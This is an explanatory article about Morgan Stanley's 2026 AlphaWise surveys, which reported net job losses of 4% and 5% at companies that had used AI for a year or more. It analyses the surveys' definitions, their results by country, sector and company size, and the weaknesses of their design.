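# Morgan Stanley's survey finding of net job cuts at companies using AI

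## The survey and the terms needed to read it

Morgan Stanley, an American investment bank, published two surveys in 2026 that asked executives how artificial intelligence (AI) had affected their workforces. All the executives worked at companies that had used AI for at least a year. On average, they reported more jobs removed or left empty than new people hired. Morgan Stanley's *AI's Impact Accelerates* (2026) gives the net loss as 4% in the first survey, and Pound Sterling Live's *Bank of England Faces Mounting AI-induced Labour Shock* gives it as 5% in the second. The executives also reported retraining, and believed that AI had made their companies more productive.

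### Who asked, and for whom

Morgan Stanley Research is the department of the bank whose analysts study companies and industries for investors. Its in-house survey and data unit, AlphaWise, ran both surveys. A team under Stephen Byrd, the bank's Global Head of Thematic and Sustainability Research, covers AI. "Thematic" research follows trends that cut across many industries, such as AI or ageing populations. Michelle Weaver, a strategist for US shares, works on AI with Byrd. Rachel Fletcher, who heads sustainability research for Europe, co-wrote the first survey report. eWeek's *UK Leads Major Economies in AI-Related Job Losses* reports that she called the survey's findings an "early warning sign".

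The intended readers are people deciding which shares to buy, and this influenced what the bank chose to publish. Morgan Stanley's summary of the first survey ends with advice to investors, including a suggestion to watch staffing and education companies, which may profit as employers retrain their workers. Fletcher (2026), in *AI at Work*, an episode of the bank's podcast, was less hopeful about staffing firms, which could lose business if AI displaces the workers they place. Fletcher also reported that shares in the European companies cutting headcount most had outperformed those of companies hiring more actively, so a net job loss can be good news for shareholders. Morgan Stanley also does business with companies that its analysts cover, and its research notes carry a standard warning that this could affect their objectivity. This helps explain why the public summaries contain a good deal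 about savings and profits and very little about what happened to the people who lost their jobs, though it is not evidence that anyone shaded the survey results.

### What the bank had expected

Morgan Stanley had not forecast a net loss of jobs. In August 2025 its analysts estimated that full adoption of AI would be worth $920 billion a year to the companies in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies listed in the United States. Axios' *AI could save firms nearly $1 trillion a year, study finds* reported that this sum, after subtracting the cost of putting AI in place, equalled more than 40% of what those companies spent on pay. About $490 billion would come from software that can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, and $430 billion from humanoid robots and similar machines.

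Lichtenberg (2025), in *The AI revolution will cut nearly $1 trillion a year*, read the estimate roughly as a forecast of mass job cuts, attributing the savings largely to software agents and robots doing human jobs. Morgan Stanley's *AI Could Affect 90% of Occupations* (2025), a public summary from September of that year, held instead that AI could raise employment on balance. It argued this partly on the grounds that electrification and the internet had destroyed some kinds of work and created others, and partly on the grounds that AI itself would require new work, for example in data governance, compliance and information security. Heather Berger, an economist at the bank, also expected AI to create whole new professions.

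Weaver later explained that the 90% in the title counted jobs in which AI could automate or assist at least part of the work, and that the bank did not expect 90% of jobs to disappear. The $920 billion was not a prediction for any particular year. Byrd thought it would probably take many years to reach, and that some companies might never adopt AI fully. He told Axios that adoption would reduce headcount in some cases and free employees for more valuable work in others. Axios added that companies might reduce headcount by not replacing people who left, without large rounds of layoffs.

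The forecast describes a distant state of full adoption, while the surveys cover the twelve months before an executive answered the questions, so a short-run loss could still precede a long-run gain. But Byrd said of the first survey, "The magnitude of net job loss surprised us," and added that the results probably showed the worst case for the workforce.

### Two waves and a September headline

Morgan Stanley calls each round of the survey a "wave". The results of Wave 1 appeared in January and February 2026. AlphaWise surveyed companies in five sectors: retail and distribution of consumer staples (food and household goods), property management and development, transportation, healthcare equipment and services, and cars and car parts. The bank picked these sectors because it expected AI to affect them most in the near term, and in its 2025 forecast it had predicted the biggest gains for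 the first three. Wave 2 followed in May and covered banking, software, technology hardware, semiconductors and professional services. Hardware and semiconductors had been near the bottom of the 2025 forecast.

The two waves cover different industries, so the increase in net job cuts from 4% to 5% does not establish a trend. It could equally mean that banks and software companies had been cutting more than retailers and carmakers all along. Executives in each wave described the preceding year, so Wave 1 mostly covers 2025, and Wave 2 runs into the spring of 2026.

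In September 2026 the finding circulated again, this time as evidence that the companies furthest along in adopting AI were already cutting jobs. It is unclear whether this account was based on a new survey. The closest wording from Morgan Stanley is in *Why the biggest AI opportunity is still ahead* (Zentner and Wolfe, 2026), a 26 August article for customers of E*TRADE, the bank's online brokerage. Ellen Zentner and Sarah Wolfe, of the bank's wealth management arm, wrote that AlphaWise surveys of "advanced AI adopters" pointed to retraining in the affected roles, alongside some role reductions and new hiring. They based the article on a mid-July report, gave no new figures and mentioned no third wave.

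In September, the bank's economists published a separate note on AI and jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash*, describes the note, by Berger's team, as a study of the households most exposed to AI. Nearly 70% of workers in highly exposed occupations had a bachelor's degree, against about 10% in the least exposed, and their median pay was more than double that of the least exposed. Berger's team argued that many of these households were safer than they seemed because they owned enough shares to cushion a loss of earnings. InternetUA's *Morgan Stanley назвав тих, хто найбільше виграє від ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of Business Insider's coverage, adds that the youngest workers in this group were the most vulnerable. As both articles describe it, the analysis is based on occupations and household wealth and uses no executives' reports of job cuts, so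 it neither repeats nor updates the AlphaWise result.

The safest course is to date the 4% to the survey's winter 2026 wave and the 5% to its spring wave. Neither figure measures what companies were doing in September.

Morgan Stanley's *AI and Jobs*, which looks at the labour market as a whole, finds limited disruption so far. It gives the example of law firms, which use AI widely for drafting and document review and still hire junior lawyers in large numbers. This finding and the survey's can both be true, because AlphaWise surveyed companies with some experience of AI in selected industries, and job losses there could be too small, or too well offset by gains elsewhere, to noticeably change employment across a whole economy.

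### Three kinds of adopter

To take part in Morgan Stanley's survey, a company had to have used AI for at least one year, and Fletcher noted that most in Wave 1 had used it for more than two. A retailer that has run a customer-service chatbot since 2023 therefore counts as an AI adopter, while a competitor that rebuilt its entire operation around AI nine months ago does not. Companies that have used AI for longer probably also use it more deeply to some extent, but the survey selected only for length of use. The published breakdown of Wave 1 is by country, sector, company size and the experience of the workers affected, so it does not provide the comparison between heavy and light users of AI that "furthest along" suggests.

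The bank's stock analysts use the word "adopter" in another sense, for a company they expect to benefit from using AI. Every six months they sort the listed companies they follow by how AI is likely to affect them. *Mapping AI's Rate of Change* (Byrd, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), published in February, presents the fifth round, which covers about 3,600 stocks. The other labels include "enabler", broadly for companies that sell what AI runs on, such as equipment for data centres, and "disrupted", for companies whose business AI threatens. The analysts assign these labels themselves, so an adopter's executives need not have answered any questions.

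The bank also calls this sorting exercise a survey, which makes it easy to confuse with the AlphaWise survey, since both produced numbers about jobs. Over the following one to two years, the analysts expected AI to leave the workforce stable at 2,828 companies, shrink it at 664 and enlarge it at 102. These are predictions by outsiders, whereas the AlphaWise figures are reports by insiders about a year that had already passed. Byrd and colleagues blur this distinction in one place, where they write that a net 35% of European companies "plan" to reduce their workforce, although the underlying chart shows that analysts expected a decrease at 37% of companies and an increase at 2%.

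Mixing the two groups would also lead to false conclusions about profits. Operating margins, the share of revenue left after running costs, rose by 3.1 percentage points at the listed adopters between 2024 and 2025, about twice the rise for a broad index of world shares. The 4% job loss comes from a different set of companies, and the bank has published nothing that links the two figures company by company, so they don't show that job cuts raised margins.

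Zentner and Wolfe add one more term, "deep adopters", for companies that have moved beyond trying AI and built it into their everyday operations. They cite Stanford University's AI Index, which puts AI adoption among organisations at 88%, and a separate study that found only about a fifth of S&P 500 companies had AI in production or deeply embedded in their business in 2025. If the AlphaWise companies resemble businesses in general, many of them would not be deep adopters despite having used AI for years, and the same article's description of them as "advanced" would be generous.

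### Counting the jobs

AlphaWise's net figure combines three counts, one of which is *eliminated* jobs, meaning positions a company removes. Suppose a company of 1,000 people removes 100 positions over a year, perhaps because software now processes its invoices. It may have dismissed far fewer than 100 people, since some of those who held the positions may have moved to other work inside the company.

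Meanwhile 200 other employees retire or leave for new employers. The company replaces 80 of them and leaves the remaining 120 positions empty. Those 120 jobs are *not backfilled*. Nobody has been dismissed from them, and the person who pays the price is a job-seeker who never sees the vacancy. Finally the company hires 180 people into positions that did not exist before, as *new hires*. The net job change is

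180 − 100 − 120 = −40,

or a loss of 4% of the original workforce.

This sum excludes the 80 replacements because each offsets a departure. An executive answering quickly could easily count them as new hires. New hires would then total 260, and the company would report a net gain of 4%. Morgan Stanley describes the hiring in its survey as "due to AI", which suggests that it meant to exclude ordinary replacements, but its public summary does not include the wording that executives saw.

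The calculation also leaves out retraining. An employee who learns to check the software's invoices and stays at the company changes none of the three counts, however different the work has become. A small net figure can also result from a large number of changes. In the example, 400 positions were cut, left unfilled or created to produce a net change of 40. The people hired are unlikely to be the people whose jobs were cut, so the net figure is a poor guide to how many workers AI affected.

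Press reports have sometimes combined the first two counts. ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI as a license to reduce headcount* put jobs lost at British companies in Wave 1 at 23% and new hires at 15%. The 23% must include jobs not backfilled, because otherwise subtracting it from the hires would not give the 8% net loss that the bank reported for Britain. It therefore does not mean that nearly a quarter of British staff were dismissed.

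Descriptions of the survey differ on AI's role in the job cuts. According to Morgan Stanley's summary of Wave 1, AI adoption led to the elimination of jobs, while Fletcher said more loosely that AI "contributed to" it. The summary also describes the 4% as a decline in headcount, which would ordinarily include every change in a workforce, whatever the reason. The total change in headcount can differ widely from the change due to AI. If our company of 1,000 also opened a warehouse and hired 100 people for reasons unrelated to AI, its headcount would have grown by 6%, but its executive could still truthfully report that AI had reduced its jobs by 4%.

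## What Morgan Stanley's surveys found

Executives in both waves reported that AI had removed more jobs from their companies than it had added. In Wave 1, AlphaWise surveyed 935 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and Australia. Morgan Stanley reports that over the previous twelve months AI had led their companies to eliminate 11% of jobs and leave another 12% unfilled, while new hires came to 18%. The bank puts the net loss at 4%, although the rounded shares give 5%. Pound Sterling Live reports that all three figures were higher in Wave 2, with a net loss of 5%.

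| | Wave 1 (January–February 2026) | Wave 2 (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Sectors | Retail and distribution of consumer staples; property; transportation; healthcare equipment and services; cars and car parts | Banking; software; technology hardware; semiconductors; professional services |
| Jobs eliminated | 11% | 12% |
| Jobs not backfilled | 12% | 15% |
| New hires | 18% | 22% |
| Net job change | −4% | −5% |
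| Productivity gain from AI | 11.5% | 9.6% |

In both waves, companies reported more hires than eliminated positions because of AI. Those two counts alone would give a net job gain of 7% in Wave 1 and 10% in Wave 2. The net loss comes entirely from positions that companies did not refill after someone left, which made up more than half of all lost jobs. These losses are hard to attribute to AI, because a company may also leave a position empty when sales are weak or no suitable candidate applies.

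The surveys are poor evidence of mass layoffs, because dismissals could account for at most the 11% or 12% of positions that companies eliminated.

The net loss differs by only one percentage point between the waves, but the three counts add up to 41% of jobs in Wave 1 and 49% in Wave 2. Banks, software companies and the other Wave 2 businesses were apparently rearranging their workforces more than retailers and carmakers were.

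### Britain hired less and America cut less

Morgan Stanley's public summary of Wave 1 leaves Britain out of its list of countries, but the British results attracted the most press attention. Byrd and colleagues reproduce the job figures for all five countries. The productivity figures in the table below come from their report and from Fletcher, who gave a single range for Britain and Germany.

| Wave 1 | Eliminated or not backfilled | New hires | Net job change | Productivity gain |
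|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17% | 19% | +2% | 10.8% |
| Germany | 24% | 20% | −4% | 10–11% |
| Australia | 24% | 20% | −4% | 14% |
| Japan | 24% | 17% | −7% | 12% |
| Britain | 23% | 15% | −8% | 10–11% |

American companies appear to have had a net gain in jobs because they eliminated or left unfilled only 17% of jobs, against 23% or 24% in the other countries surveyed. Their hiring rate was 19%, slightly below the 20% in Germany and Australia. Fletcher nonetheless attributed the American gain to AI-related hiring, and eWeek wrote that American companies had used their productivity gains to expand hiring.

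British companies shed jobs at about the same rate as German, Japanese and Australian ones, but hired far fewer people. If they had hired at the German rate, their net job loss would have been 3%, smaller than Germany's. Fletcher also said low hiring was the main reason for the British result, and that British companies had left many positions unfilled. The combined British total of eliminated and unfilled positions was no higher than elsewhere, which suggests that British companies eliminated relatively few positions outright.

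Low hiring in Britain has plausible causes besides AI. Fletcher mentioned higher labour costs and rising unemployment among young people. eWeek adds that unemployment had reached 5.1%, close to a five-year high, and that employers faced large increases in the minimum wage and in National Insurance, a payroll tax. Fletcher conceded that it was hard to separate the effect of AI from that of the wider economy.

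Rebecca Hinds, who heads a research institute on AI and work at the software company Glean, put more of the blame on management. She told ITPro that British boardrooms were especially prone to "cutting first and measuring later", possibly under pressure from shareholders, and that executives often reduced headcount before AI had made anyone more productive. The executives themselves would disagree, since those in Britain and Germany reported productivity gains of 10% to 11%. But these were their own estimates, and an executive who has already cut jobs on the strength of AI has a reason to believe that it works. (eWeek and ITPro both give the British gain as 11.5%, which appears to be the average for all five countries.)

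In Wave 2, British companies reported a net job loss of 6% and German companies a net gain of 1%. Germany's improvement from −4% in Wave 1 does not necessarily mean that German employers had changed their behavior, because Wave 1 included the struggling car industry and Wave 2 did not.

If Wave 2 covered the same five countries and weighted them equally, its average loss of 5% would mean that the United States, Japan and Australia lost an average of nearly 7%. At least one of them would then have done worse than Britain, which fits the bank's cautious wording that Britain "remains among the most impacted". A loss that large would also cast doubt on whether the American net gain in Wave 1 extended to banks and software companies.

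### Carmakers, property companies and company size

Carmakers and their suppliers reported the largest net job loss of any sector in Wave 1, at 10%. Property management and development companies reported a net gain of 1%.

Both results look different in Europe, which in this survey means Britain and Germany. European car companies lost 13% of jobs, which Fletcher thought might reflect persistently weak sales as well as cost-cutting with AI. Weak European sales cannot fully explain the sector's losses, because car companies outside Europe must have lost around 8% of jobs for the average across all five countries to be 10%, again assuming equal weights.

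European property companies lost 6% to 7% of jobs, about as much as European companies in consumer staples and healthcare. Transportation had the smallest European loss, at 3%. For property to show a net gain of 1% overall, companies in the other three countries must have added jobs at a rate of roughly 6%, so the overall gain doesn't show that property jobs are safe from AI. The survey covered 935 executives across five countries and five sectors, so some of these groups must be small, and their figures are less reliable than the overall average.

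The differences by company size were larger than those by country or sector. Companies with fewer than 49 employees reported a net job gain of 4% and kept more of their existing staff than larger ones did. Companies with 501 to 1,000 employees reported a net loss of 15%. At those rates, a company of 40 people would add one or two jobs, while a company of 800 would lose 120.

Morgan Stanley concluded that job cuts were more pronounced in larger corporations. This holds for these two groups, but 15% was the highest loss at any size. If the survey also included companies with more than 1,000 employees, they lost a smaller share of their jobs, and losses did not simply increase with size.

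The bank's summary doesn't explain the gap. It may exist because employees of small companies tend to do several kinds of work. At a company of 30, the person who processes invoices probably also answers the phone and orders supplies, so software that takes over the invoices doesn't replace the whole job. A company of 800 may have a whole team that only processes invoices.

### Productivity gains

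Almost every company in Wave 1 reported that AI had made it more productive. Nearly half put the gain at 1% to 10%, about a third at 11% to 20%, and 14% at more than 20%. Healthcare companies reported the largest gains of the five sectors and property companies the smallest. The property result is surprising because Morgan Stanley's forecast had placed the sector among the three with the most to gain, with potential savings of more than a year's pre-tax earnings once companies had fully adopted AI.

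Executives' estimates of how much AI had raised productivity were a poor guide to what happened to jobs. In some groups, larger gains did go with larger job losses. Property had the smallest productivity gain and a net increase in jobs, and in Wave 2 British companies reported the largest gain, 10.3%, and an above-average job loss. But in Wave 1 Australian companies reported the largest gain and only an average job loss, while German companies reported the smallest gain and lost jobs at the same rate as Australian ones. Wave 2 companies overall reported a smaller productivity gain than Wave 1 companies and a slightly larger net job loss.

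Taken literally, the two Wave 1 averages also imply that the companies were growing. A workforce that is 4% smaller, but in which each person produces 11.5% more, produces about 7% more in total:

0.96 × 1.115 ≈ 1.07

The same calculation for Wave 2 gives an increase of about 4%. It is only rough, because averages across companies of very different sizes may not combine in this way. Still, if the executives' estimates are anywhere near right, their companies used a good part of the gain to increase output rather than to cut payroll.

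Companies report such gains less often when they speak to investors. Morgan Stanley's analysts searched more than 10,000 transcripts of earnings calls and conferences for statements that quantified a benefit from AI. According to Zentner and Wolfe, about 25% of S&P 500 companies had made at least one such statement as of July 2026, up from 15% in the third quarter of 2025. The 25% figure is lower than "almost every company" partly because the S&P 500 includes companies that hardly use AI. Companies are probably also more willing to give a survey company a rough estimate than to give shareholders a figure they may later check.

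### Who lost jobs and who moved to new work

In Wave 1, companies most often eliminated or left unfilled the jobs of early-career workers, a group that Morgan Stanley says includes people with no previous experience. Workers with two to ten years of experience were the most likely to be retrained or moved to other work within the company. The bank found this pattern in all sectors and regions, but the net job change varied between countries, from a gain to a loss.

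In Wave 2, by contrast, the most exposed workers were those with less than ten years of experience, a group that includes many people in their late twenties and early thirties who would not normally count as beginners. Yet when asked whom their companies would most like to hire over the next year, executives favoured candidates with two to ten years of experience.

People in this middle group thus appear among both the most exposed employees and the most attractive candidates. Both can be true if companies are replacing some mid-level jobs with others. A bank might cut the job of an analyst who has spent five years compiling reports, then retrain the analyst or hire someone equally experienced to check reports compiled by software. Alternatively, most of the losses in the under-ten group may have fallen on people with less than two years of experience, as the Wave 1 results suggest.

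The evidence on graduates is less clear. Pound Sterling Live describes graduate hiring as relatively resilient "at around 40%", without explaining what the percentage refers to. It may be the share of companies that planned to hire graduates, which would not show how many they would take or whether they used to take more. The same article reports that companies were slowing replacement hiring, particularly in junior roles, and preferred mid-level workers who could supervise AI systems or fit them into existing work.

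### Retraining and new roles

The Wave 1 companies had retrained 27% of their employees over the previous twelve months. This is more than twice the share of jobs they eliminated and more than the share they filled with new hires.

The 27% figure counts the employees who were retrained but doesn't show how much they learned. An afternoon's course on writing instructions for a chatbot and six months of preparation for a new occupation could both count as retraining. The figure also doesn't show how many of them would otherwise have lost their jobs. Zentner and Wolfe write that the retraining was in roles that AI affected, which suggests that companies used it at least partly as an alternative to replacing people. But some of the retrained employees may have been in no danger of losing their jobs, and some may have lost them later.

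Morgan Stanley's public summaries give new hires as 18% and 22% of jobs, but don't list the positions they filled. The closest thing to a description is Fletcher's account of what American companies in Wave 1 wanted from AI. Their most common aims were to boost productivity, tailor their dealings with individual customers, and get results from data faster. They also used AI for search, generating content, dashboards that display business data, and virtual agents that deal with customers or carry out tasks. Somebody has to install and supervise these systems, so some of the new hires presumably did that work.

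The detailed lists of new AI jobs that circulated in the press in 2026 come from the bank's forecasts. *Morgan Stanley predicts AI won't let you retire early* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises a February report in which the bank's analysts expected companies to appoint "chief AI officers" to guide the use of AI across departments. The analysts also expected many more jobs in AI governance (data compliance, internal policy and information security), especially in sensitive fields such as healthcare.

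The analysts expected technology companies to have roles that combine the work of a product manager and an engineer. A product manager decides what software should do and traditionally leaves the programming to others. With AI tools that write code from plain-English instructions, the same person could build a first version before handing it to engineers. They also expected jobs specific to other industries, such as supply-chain analysts who work with AI in consumer companies, engineers who predict when machines will need maintenance, and specialists who oversee AI diagnosis in hospitals.

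The report repeated the bank's comparison of AI with earlier technologies such as spreadsheets, which reduced the need for some bookkeeping clerks in the 1980s but also gave financial analysts time for more complex work and led to new professions in finance. Lichtenberg questioned whether the comparison holds, because AI can take over reasoning and judgement that earlier office software left to people. The survey can't settle this disagreement. It shows that AI adopters were hiring in considerable numbers, but people hired because of AI may be filling kinds of jobs that existed before it. For example, a retailer whose new software brings in more orders may need more drivers.

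Many of the hires may have been of this ordinary kind. In September, Morgan Stanley's economists still considered new AI-related occupations too few to support firm conclusions, according to InternetUA. That would be hard to explain if companies in ten industries had been filling a fifth of their jobs with new roles such as AI governance officer.

*Morgan Stanley sees AI jobs surge in 3 areas related to AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the bank's analysts also saw a reason to expect less hiring. In March, they observed that companies had typically needed more employees to increase their revenue, and that AI was changing this relationship. The article also described growing demand for workers in three areas connected with AI, so the analysts evidently expected some parts of the labour market to gain while other companies grew without adding staff.

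### How the bank interpreted the results

The full Wave 1 report, dated 15 January 2026, has the phrase "surprising depth of impact" in its title, which fits the bank's earlier optimism about employment. Byrd treated the result as an early warning. He saw signs of disruption in the data but thought it too early to say definitively that AI was one of the main forces behind recent changes in the labour market.

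Byrd called the result a likely worst case because the survey covered experienced users of AI in sectors where the bank expected a large effect. Companies that had only just started using AI, or that worked in less affected industries, had presumably lost fewer jobs. This is a sensible argument about other companies at the time, but it doesn't show that future losses will be no larger. Byrd expected AI to keep improving rapidly, and companies that were beginners in 2025 will in time have used it for as long as the surveyed companies had. A few months after his remark, Wave 2 found a slightly larger loss in five other industries.

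Morgan Stanley described the Wave 2 results as "workforce reshaping" rather than mass unemployment. The figures give this some support, since the jobs that companies cut, left unfilled or created totalled almost ten times the net loss. However, the phrase tends to obscure who benefits. It fits the experience of an employee who is trained and moves to a better job, but probably not that of a school-leaver who applies for a position the company has decided not to fill.

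Morgan Stanley also compared the survey with its stock analysts' expectations. Byrd and colleagues wrote that the analysts' pessimism about European headcount reinforced the survey's results for Britain and Germany. The agreement is weaker elsewhere. Japanese executives reported the second-largest loss in Wave 1, yet the analysts expected AI to shrink the workforce at only 13% of Japanese companies over the next one to two years, about a third of the European share. In North America, the analysts expected reductions at 14% of companies and increases at 3%, although American executives had reported a net gain. The analysts were looking ahead and covered many more industries, so these differences don't show that either source is wrong.

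Two of the bank's European economists, Jean-Francois Ouvrard and Jens Eisenschmidt, wrote a more sceptical page in the same report. They found that employment in the euro area was growing more slowly than before and productivity had picked up, roughly as one would expect if AI were replacing workers. But most of the improvement in productivity came from manufacturing and from trade, travel and food services, where business was recovering from a weak period. In information and communication, probably the most AI-exposed sector in their data, productivity was growing no faster than before 2019. Ouvrard and Eisenschmidt concluded that the recovery looked cyclical so far, but said economy-wide data might be too slow or too noisy to show what the surveys had found.

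By autumn the bank's published work had moved on to which workers would gain and which would lose. The September note by Berger's team concerned a group it calls CHIC, people with a higher education and a high income who live in cities. InternetUA reports that the team expected AI to automate part of this group's work, but also thought the group could be among the main beneficiaries. If AI lets an experienced lawyer or engineer do more in the same hours, employers have a reason to pay that person more. Higher pay and rising asset values would make these households wealthier, and their increased spending would help create jobs for others. Sina's *AI是引擎还是杀手* (2026) describes a November industry analysis that found employment shrinking in industries that use AI heavily.

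The expected gains depend heavily on experience. The new AI-related jobs that Berger's team could identify were mostly suited to people who already earned well and had worked in the fields that AI affects most. For younger members of the group, the risk is that AI can already do part of the routine work that employers give to beginners. Walla's *מורגן סטנלי* (2026), an Israeli account of the bank's view, describes these tasks as the way people used to start a career. The surveys likewise found that early-career workers lost the most positions and that companies were looking for people with a few years of experience.

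## What the survey design can and cannot show

In Wave 1, companies eliminated 11% of jobs, left another 12% unfilled and made new hires equal to 18%. These figures imply a net loss of 5%, but Morgan Stanley reports 4%. Rounding can explain the difference. Each of the three figures could be off by up to half a percentage point, so the net loss could be anywhere between 3.5% and 6.5%. If the exact figures were 10.8%, 11.6% and 18.2%, for example, the net loss would be 4.2%, which rounds to 4%.

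The country results support this explanation. ITPro's figures for jobs lost and new hires give net losses of 8% in Britain (23% minus 15%), 7% in Japan and 4% each in Germany and Australia, and a net gain of 2% in the United States. Fletcher gives the same net results for Britain, Germany and the United States. If each country counts equally, the averages are 22.4% of jobs lost and 18.2% hired, a net loss of 4.2%.

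Wave 1 included Britain, although the bank's web page leaves it out. Without Britain, average hiring would be 19% and the net loss 3.25%, not the published 18% and 4%. *Governance and AI Adoption* (2026), a report from Morgan Stanley's Institute for Sustainable Investing, confirms this by listing the same five countries for both waves. Britain's net loss was about two and a half times the average for the other four countries. eWeek reported it as twice the international average, which is a lower multiple because that average includes Britain.

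Morgan Stanley has not published how it weighted companies when it calculated the 4% average loss, and the weighting can change the result. For example, if a company of 40 people grows by 4% and a company of 800 shrinks by 15%, the rates that Wave 1 found for those sizes, the average loss is 5.5% when each company counts equally. But together they have lost about 118 of 840 jobs, or 14%. "The average company lost 4% of its jobs" is therefore a safer reading than "4% of all jobs at these companies disappeared".

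### Who answered

The institute's report, published in August, also gives the fullest public account of how AlphaWise ran the surveys. AlphaWise conducted 935 online interviews in October 2025 and 808 in April 2026. The respondents were senior executives with detailed knowledge of their company's AI strategy and how it was being put into practice.

In Wave 1, "the past 12 months" began around October 2024 and ended almost a year before the September 2026 headline. The two waves also cover periods that overlap by about six months, so comparing them would be a poor way to measure change even if the industries were identical.

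Morgan Stanley chose the ten industries partly because its analysts expected them to benefit most from AI, and partly because investors were especially interested in AI's effect on jobs there. Both criteria probably made the average effect larger than in business as a whole, the second because investors tend to ask about job cuts in industries where they have already heard of some.

The survey also required a year's use of AI, which excludes companies that never tried it and those that gave up after six months. Suppose that 30 out of 100 equal-sized companies would qualify and lost 4% of their jobs on average, while AI did not change employment at the other 70. The loss across all 100 would be 1.2%. These numbers are invented, but surveys with wider samples do find smaller effects. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives, and nine in ten reported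 no impact on employment.

The choice of respondents could also affect the answers. Someone who helps run a company's AI strategy should know which systems it uses and what they do. But that person also has a reason to think those systems matter, and may know little about why a regional manager left a warehouse job unfilled.

The survey is still useful for learning what happened at experienced users of AI in these industries, since finding that out requires asking such companies. But the average doesn't show what happened at companies in general, or prove that using more AI leads to more job cuts.

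### The missing comparison group

A study can show that heavy users of AI cut more jobs only if it compares them with lighter users. The European car companies in Wave 1 reported a net job loss of 13%. If similar companies with little or no AI lost 5%, the gap of 8 percentage points might be due to AI. If they also lost 13%, AI probably made no difference to the total, and if they lost 20%, the AI users did better. The 13% figure is compatible with all three.

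Morgan Stanley has published no such comparison from either wave. It may have some of the data, because Fletcher knew that most Wave 1 companies had used AI for more than two years. The bank could therefore compare them with companies that had used it for one to two years. This would only partly test the claim about heavy adopters, because the length of time a company has used AI is only an indirect measure of how much it uses it.

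*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) shows what a proper comparison involves. The economists, working at Denmark's central bank, used monthly payroll records to compare companies that first used AI in 2023 with companies that had not adopted it. The adopters were already larger and employed more people in occupations that AI could affect. To separate these differences from the effect of AI, the economists measured how far each company had departed from the employment path it was already on. By late 2025, adopters had fallen behind that path by 11% more than non-adopters had.

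The Danish gap came entirely from companies with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time employees, whereas the smallest companies in Morgan Stanley's survey reported a net gain. The two results may be compatible. Suppose a 40-person company would have grown by 10% without AI but grew by 4% with it. Its executive would probably report a gain to AlphaWise because the company has more employees than before, while the Danish method would record a loss because it has fewer than it would have had without AI.

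The bank's November analysis, which Sina describes, instead compares American industries by how exposed they are to AI, and finds that employment has started to fall in the most exposed ones. The bank's team then examined the industries individually and judged that cuts in software and data processing, and in commercial banking and mortgage lending, were probably related to AI. It thought the decline in private education and company management more likely came from tighter federal regulation, a shrinking population of young people or the after-effects of the previous year's turmoil.

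This is more careful about causes than the survey, but it also doesn't separate heavy AI users from light ones. A software company that barely uses AI is still in a highly exposed industry. The team also considered job cuts a minor factor in the productivity growth it was trying to explain, which came mostly from higher output.

### How an executive could know

Some job losses are easy to attribute to AI. If a company installs software that processes invoices, then closes its invoicing team a month later and gives the work to the software, an executive can reasonably say that AI eliminated those jobs. Unfilled positions are much harder to attribute. For example, a sales assistant might leave when business is slow and the remaining staff are using a chatbot to write product descriptions, and the manager might decide to wait before advertising the job. Six months later, an executive at headquarters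 has to decide whether AI caused the vacancy.

To answer correctly, a respondent would have to know what the company would have done without AI, which nobody can observe. This is a particular problem for the surveys because their net job loss depends on jobs that were not backfilled. If AI was the reason for only half of the unfilled jobs in Wave 1, and the other figures were right, the 4% net loss would become a net gain of about 2%.

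Executives can also undercount the jobs lost to AI. A company might lose customers to a competitor that uses AI better, cut its staff and blame weak demand. Or managers may stop asking to replace people who leave because their teams now get through more work, and nobody at headquarters connects this with AI.

The phrase "new hires" adds another uncertainty. Morgan Stanley refers to American hiring "due to AI", and HRreview, a British news site for personnel managers, calls the hires in all countries new roles linked to AI. Fletcher just says "new hires". The difference can change the result completely. Suppose that a company of 1,000 people eliminated or left unfilled 230 jobs over a year, 50 of them because of AI, and hired 180 people, 30 of them because of AI:

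| What the executive counts | Jobs lost | New hires | Net job change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only changes due to AI | 50 | 30 | −2% |
| All changes | 230 | 180 | −5% |
| Losses due to AI, but all hires | 50 | 180 | +13% |
| All losses, but only hires due to AI | 230 | 30 | −20% |

A clearly worded questionnaire would prevent most of this confusion, and AlphaWise may well have used one. But Morgan Stanley hasn't published the questions, and the published figures don't show whether all the executives counted the same way.

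The effects of other economic changes are easy to mistake for those of AI because they happened at about the same time. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, while central banks were raising interest rates sharply. Higher rates make it more expensive to build, expand and hire, especially for businesses that borrow heavily, such as property developers. Some companies had also hired too many people during the post-pandemic boom and would have cut jobs anyway. eWeek reports a Bloomberg analysis that found vacancies for the jobs most susceptible to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 37% since ChatGPT's release. That drop could reflect AI, interest rates, earlier over-hiring or all three. Companies may also cite AI as the reason for an ordinary restructuring, as the consultancy Oxford Economics suspects many do.

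An executive answering an online survey can't make the kind of adjustments the bank's economists used when they tried to separate these causes in national data. Unemployment has risen somewhat among the groups most exposed to AI, but some occupations always suffer more than others when the economy slows. After adjusting for this, Morgan Stanley found that AI's effect looked limited, and might look smaller still after allowing for other shocks. Among workers aged 22 to 27, unemployment had increased most in highly exposed occupations, such as accountants and analysts, but this evidence weakened when the economists used the bank's own measure of which jobs AI can automate.

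### Britain's payroll tax and minimum wage

In Britain, AI's effect on jobs can be hard to separate from other causes. In April 2025, about halfway through the period that Wave 1 covers, the government raised employers' National Insurance from 13.8% to 15% of pay and lowered the annual salary above which employers pay it from £9,100 to £5,000. In the same month, the minimum wage rose from £11.44 to £12.21 an hour for people aged 21 and over, and by 16% for those aged 18 to 20.

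For an adult working 37.5 hours a week on the minimum wage, these changes raised the employer's annual cost by about 10%, from roughly £24,100 to £26,600, before pension contributions and any tax relief. Retailers employ many people at or near this wage, so one would expect them to hire less and to be especially cautious about young people without experience. Morgan Stanley found a similar pattern in Britain, where the job loss was due mainly to low hiring.

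The tax and AI can also cause a job loss together. For example, software that costs £25,000 a year and can do the work of one minimum-wage employee would have cost more than the employee before April 2025 and less afterwards. A company that then bought the software and cut the job could truthfully tell AlphaWise that AI had led to the loss, but it would have kept the employee without the tax and wage increases. Justin Moy, who runs a mortgage company in Chelmsford, told Bloomberg that rising staff costs were driving more small businesses to use AI and outsourcing, according to eWeek.

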